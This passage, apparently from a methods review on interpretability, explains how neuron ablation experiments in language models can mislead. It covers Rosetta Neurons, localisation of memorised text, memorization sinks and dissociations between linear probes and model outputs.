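General damage can also come from a larger set of neurons that many computations rely on. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied what they call Rosetta Neurons, which are MLP neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. To find them, the researchers ran the same text through two models and kept pairs of neurons, one from each model, in which each neuron's activations correlated more closely with its partner's than with those of any other neuron in the partner's model.

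Matching Pythia-160M with GPT-2 identified 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 MLP neurons, or about 7%, as Rosetta Neurons. Dravid and colleagues zeroed all of them and measured perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. As a control, they zeroed five random sets of 2,672 other neurons with the same distribution across layers. Removing the Rosetta Neurons raised perplexity sharply, out of proportion to their number.

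The controls match the Rosetta Neurons by layer but not by activity, so part of the damage may come from a larger change to the activations. A run with mean-ablation would help check this.

Dravid and colleagues also found that Rosetta Neurons in larger Pythia models tend to promote a narrower set of words than other neurons. A search for units that respond cleanly to one concept may therefore favour neurons whose removal also harms many of the model's other abilities. An experimenter who finds that removing "plural" neurons lowers verb agreement should also check how much this raises perplexity on text without agreeing verbs.

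### Planted facts and memorised text

In most ablation tests, nobody knows where the information is, so it is hard to tell whether the wrong units were chosen or the concept shares its units with others. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this by planting information in known places. They took 156 sentences defining things that had become well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the weight vectors through which MLP neurons write their output, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran five localisation methods and counted how many of the right neurons each one found.

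Their second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, so where in the network it is stored is unknown. Given the start of a passage, the model could reproduce the rest almost word for word. Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that each method selected for one passage, then measured how much of that passage the model forgot and how much the removal damaged its memory of other passages.

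The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which is good evidence that removing neurons can distinguish better methods from worse ones. With the best method, removing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But none of the methods could erase one passage without harming others. The other passages are a demanding control because they test the same ability on different content, and a model could do badly on them while keeping a normal perplexity.

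Later work suggests that better methods may not solve the problem. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a comparison set, the repeated stories included strings of random tokens. Removing the neurons responsible for memorised stories worsened the model's predictions on new stories more than removing those responsible for the random strings. The models had apparently memorised natural text with some of the same components they used for language in general.

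Ghosal and colleagues then tried to keep what the model learned from repeated stories separate from what it learned from other stories. During training, the repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons, and all other stories could change only the rest. The researchers therefore knew which neurons the repeated stories had changed. Removing these neurons still harmed predictions on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. Damage to other abilities therefore does not prove that the experimenter chose the wrong units.

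Ghosal and colleagues got better results with a different training scheme, which gave each repeated story its own set of neurons. These neurons were active only for that story, while the remaining neurons learned from everything. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the story-specific neurons eliminated more than half of the model's advantage on repeated stories over new ones. The model predicted general text as well as a normally trained one. The shared neurons had already learned to work without the removed ones, much as dropout prepares a network to work with some units set to zero.

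### When the probe fails and the output does not change

An ablation can also ruin a probe without changing the text the model generates. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced this result deliberately in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces a model's MLP blocks with a large set of sparse features so that contributions can be traced from one feature to the next. For each prompt, they traced back through the model both the score of a linear probe for a concept and the score of the most likely next token. Some features contributed only to the probe, some only to the token, and some to both.

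The table shows the results of removing each group in turn. Each cell gives the probe's score after the removal, followed by the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

| Model and concept | Intact score | Probe-only nodes removed | Token-only nodes removed | Shared nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 / 0% | 101.8 / 100% | 36.5 / 38% |
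| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 / 25% | 41.8 / 100% | 2.9 / 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 / 0% | 0.43 / 100% | 0.67 / 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 / 0% | 0.09 / 100% | 0.08 / 17% |

The toxicity results show a double dissociation in both models. Removing the probe-only nodes lowered the probe's score and never changed the token, while removing the token-only nodes always changed the token and hardly affected the score. The evidence for a double dissociation is weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only nodes changed a quarter of the tokens, and in Llama it didn't lower the probe's score.

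Part of the separation follows from the design, because Palit and colleagues chose the nodes by their contributions to the same two quantities they later measured. They also checked only whether the top token changed, which can miss a large fall in its probability. Even so, the toxicity results show that a probe's score can drop sharply while the immediate output stays the same.

An unchanged output after ablation has two possible explanations. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic comment and then mentions the platform, after which the model predicts "removed". If the model still predicts "removed" after ablation lowers the probe's score, the ablation may have removed the model's recognition of toxicity without damaging its English. Alternatively, the model may never have used the information the probe read, because the words "harassment report"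 are enough to predict "removed". Elazar and colleagues found a likely case of the second kind in BERT, where erasing information about the start of phrases did not harm word prediction.

To test whether the model was using the information that the ablation removed, the experimenter needs a task that the model can't do without the concept. For toxicity, the task could use pairs of reports that are identical except that one quotes a toxic comment and the other a harmless one. The experimenter then asks the model whether the comment in each report breaks the rules. If the ablated model gives the same answer for both reports but still writes normally on other topics, the removal was precise and the model had been using the information. If it still tells the two comments apart, it didn't need what the ablation removed.

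In the second case, refitting the probe narrows down the reason. If a new probe can still detect toxicity, the model may be using another copy. If new probes fail too, including nonlinear ones, the model probably uses information from other layers or token positions. A counterfactual replacement can then show whether the intact model uses the selected units. For grammatical number, if replacing the units' values with those from a singular sentence changes the verb the model produces after a plural subject, the model uses these units, even if it can still produce the right verb without them. If only the probe's output changes, the probe was reading a signal that the model doesn't use to select the verb.
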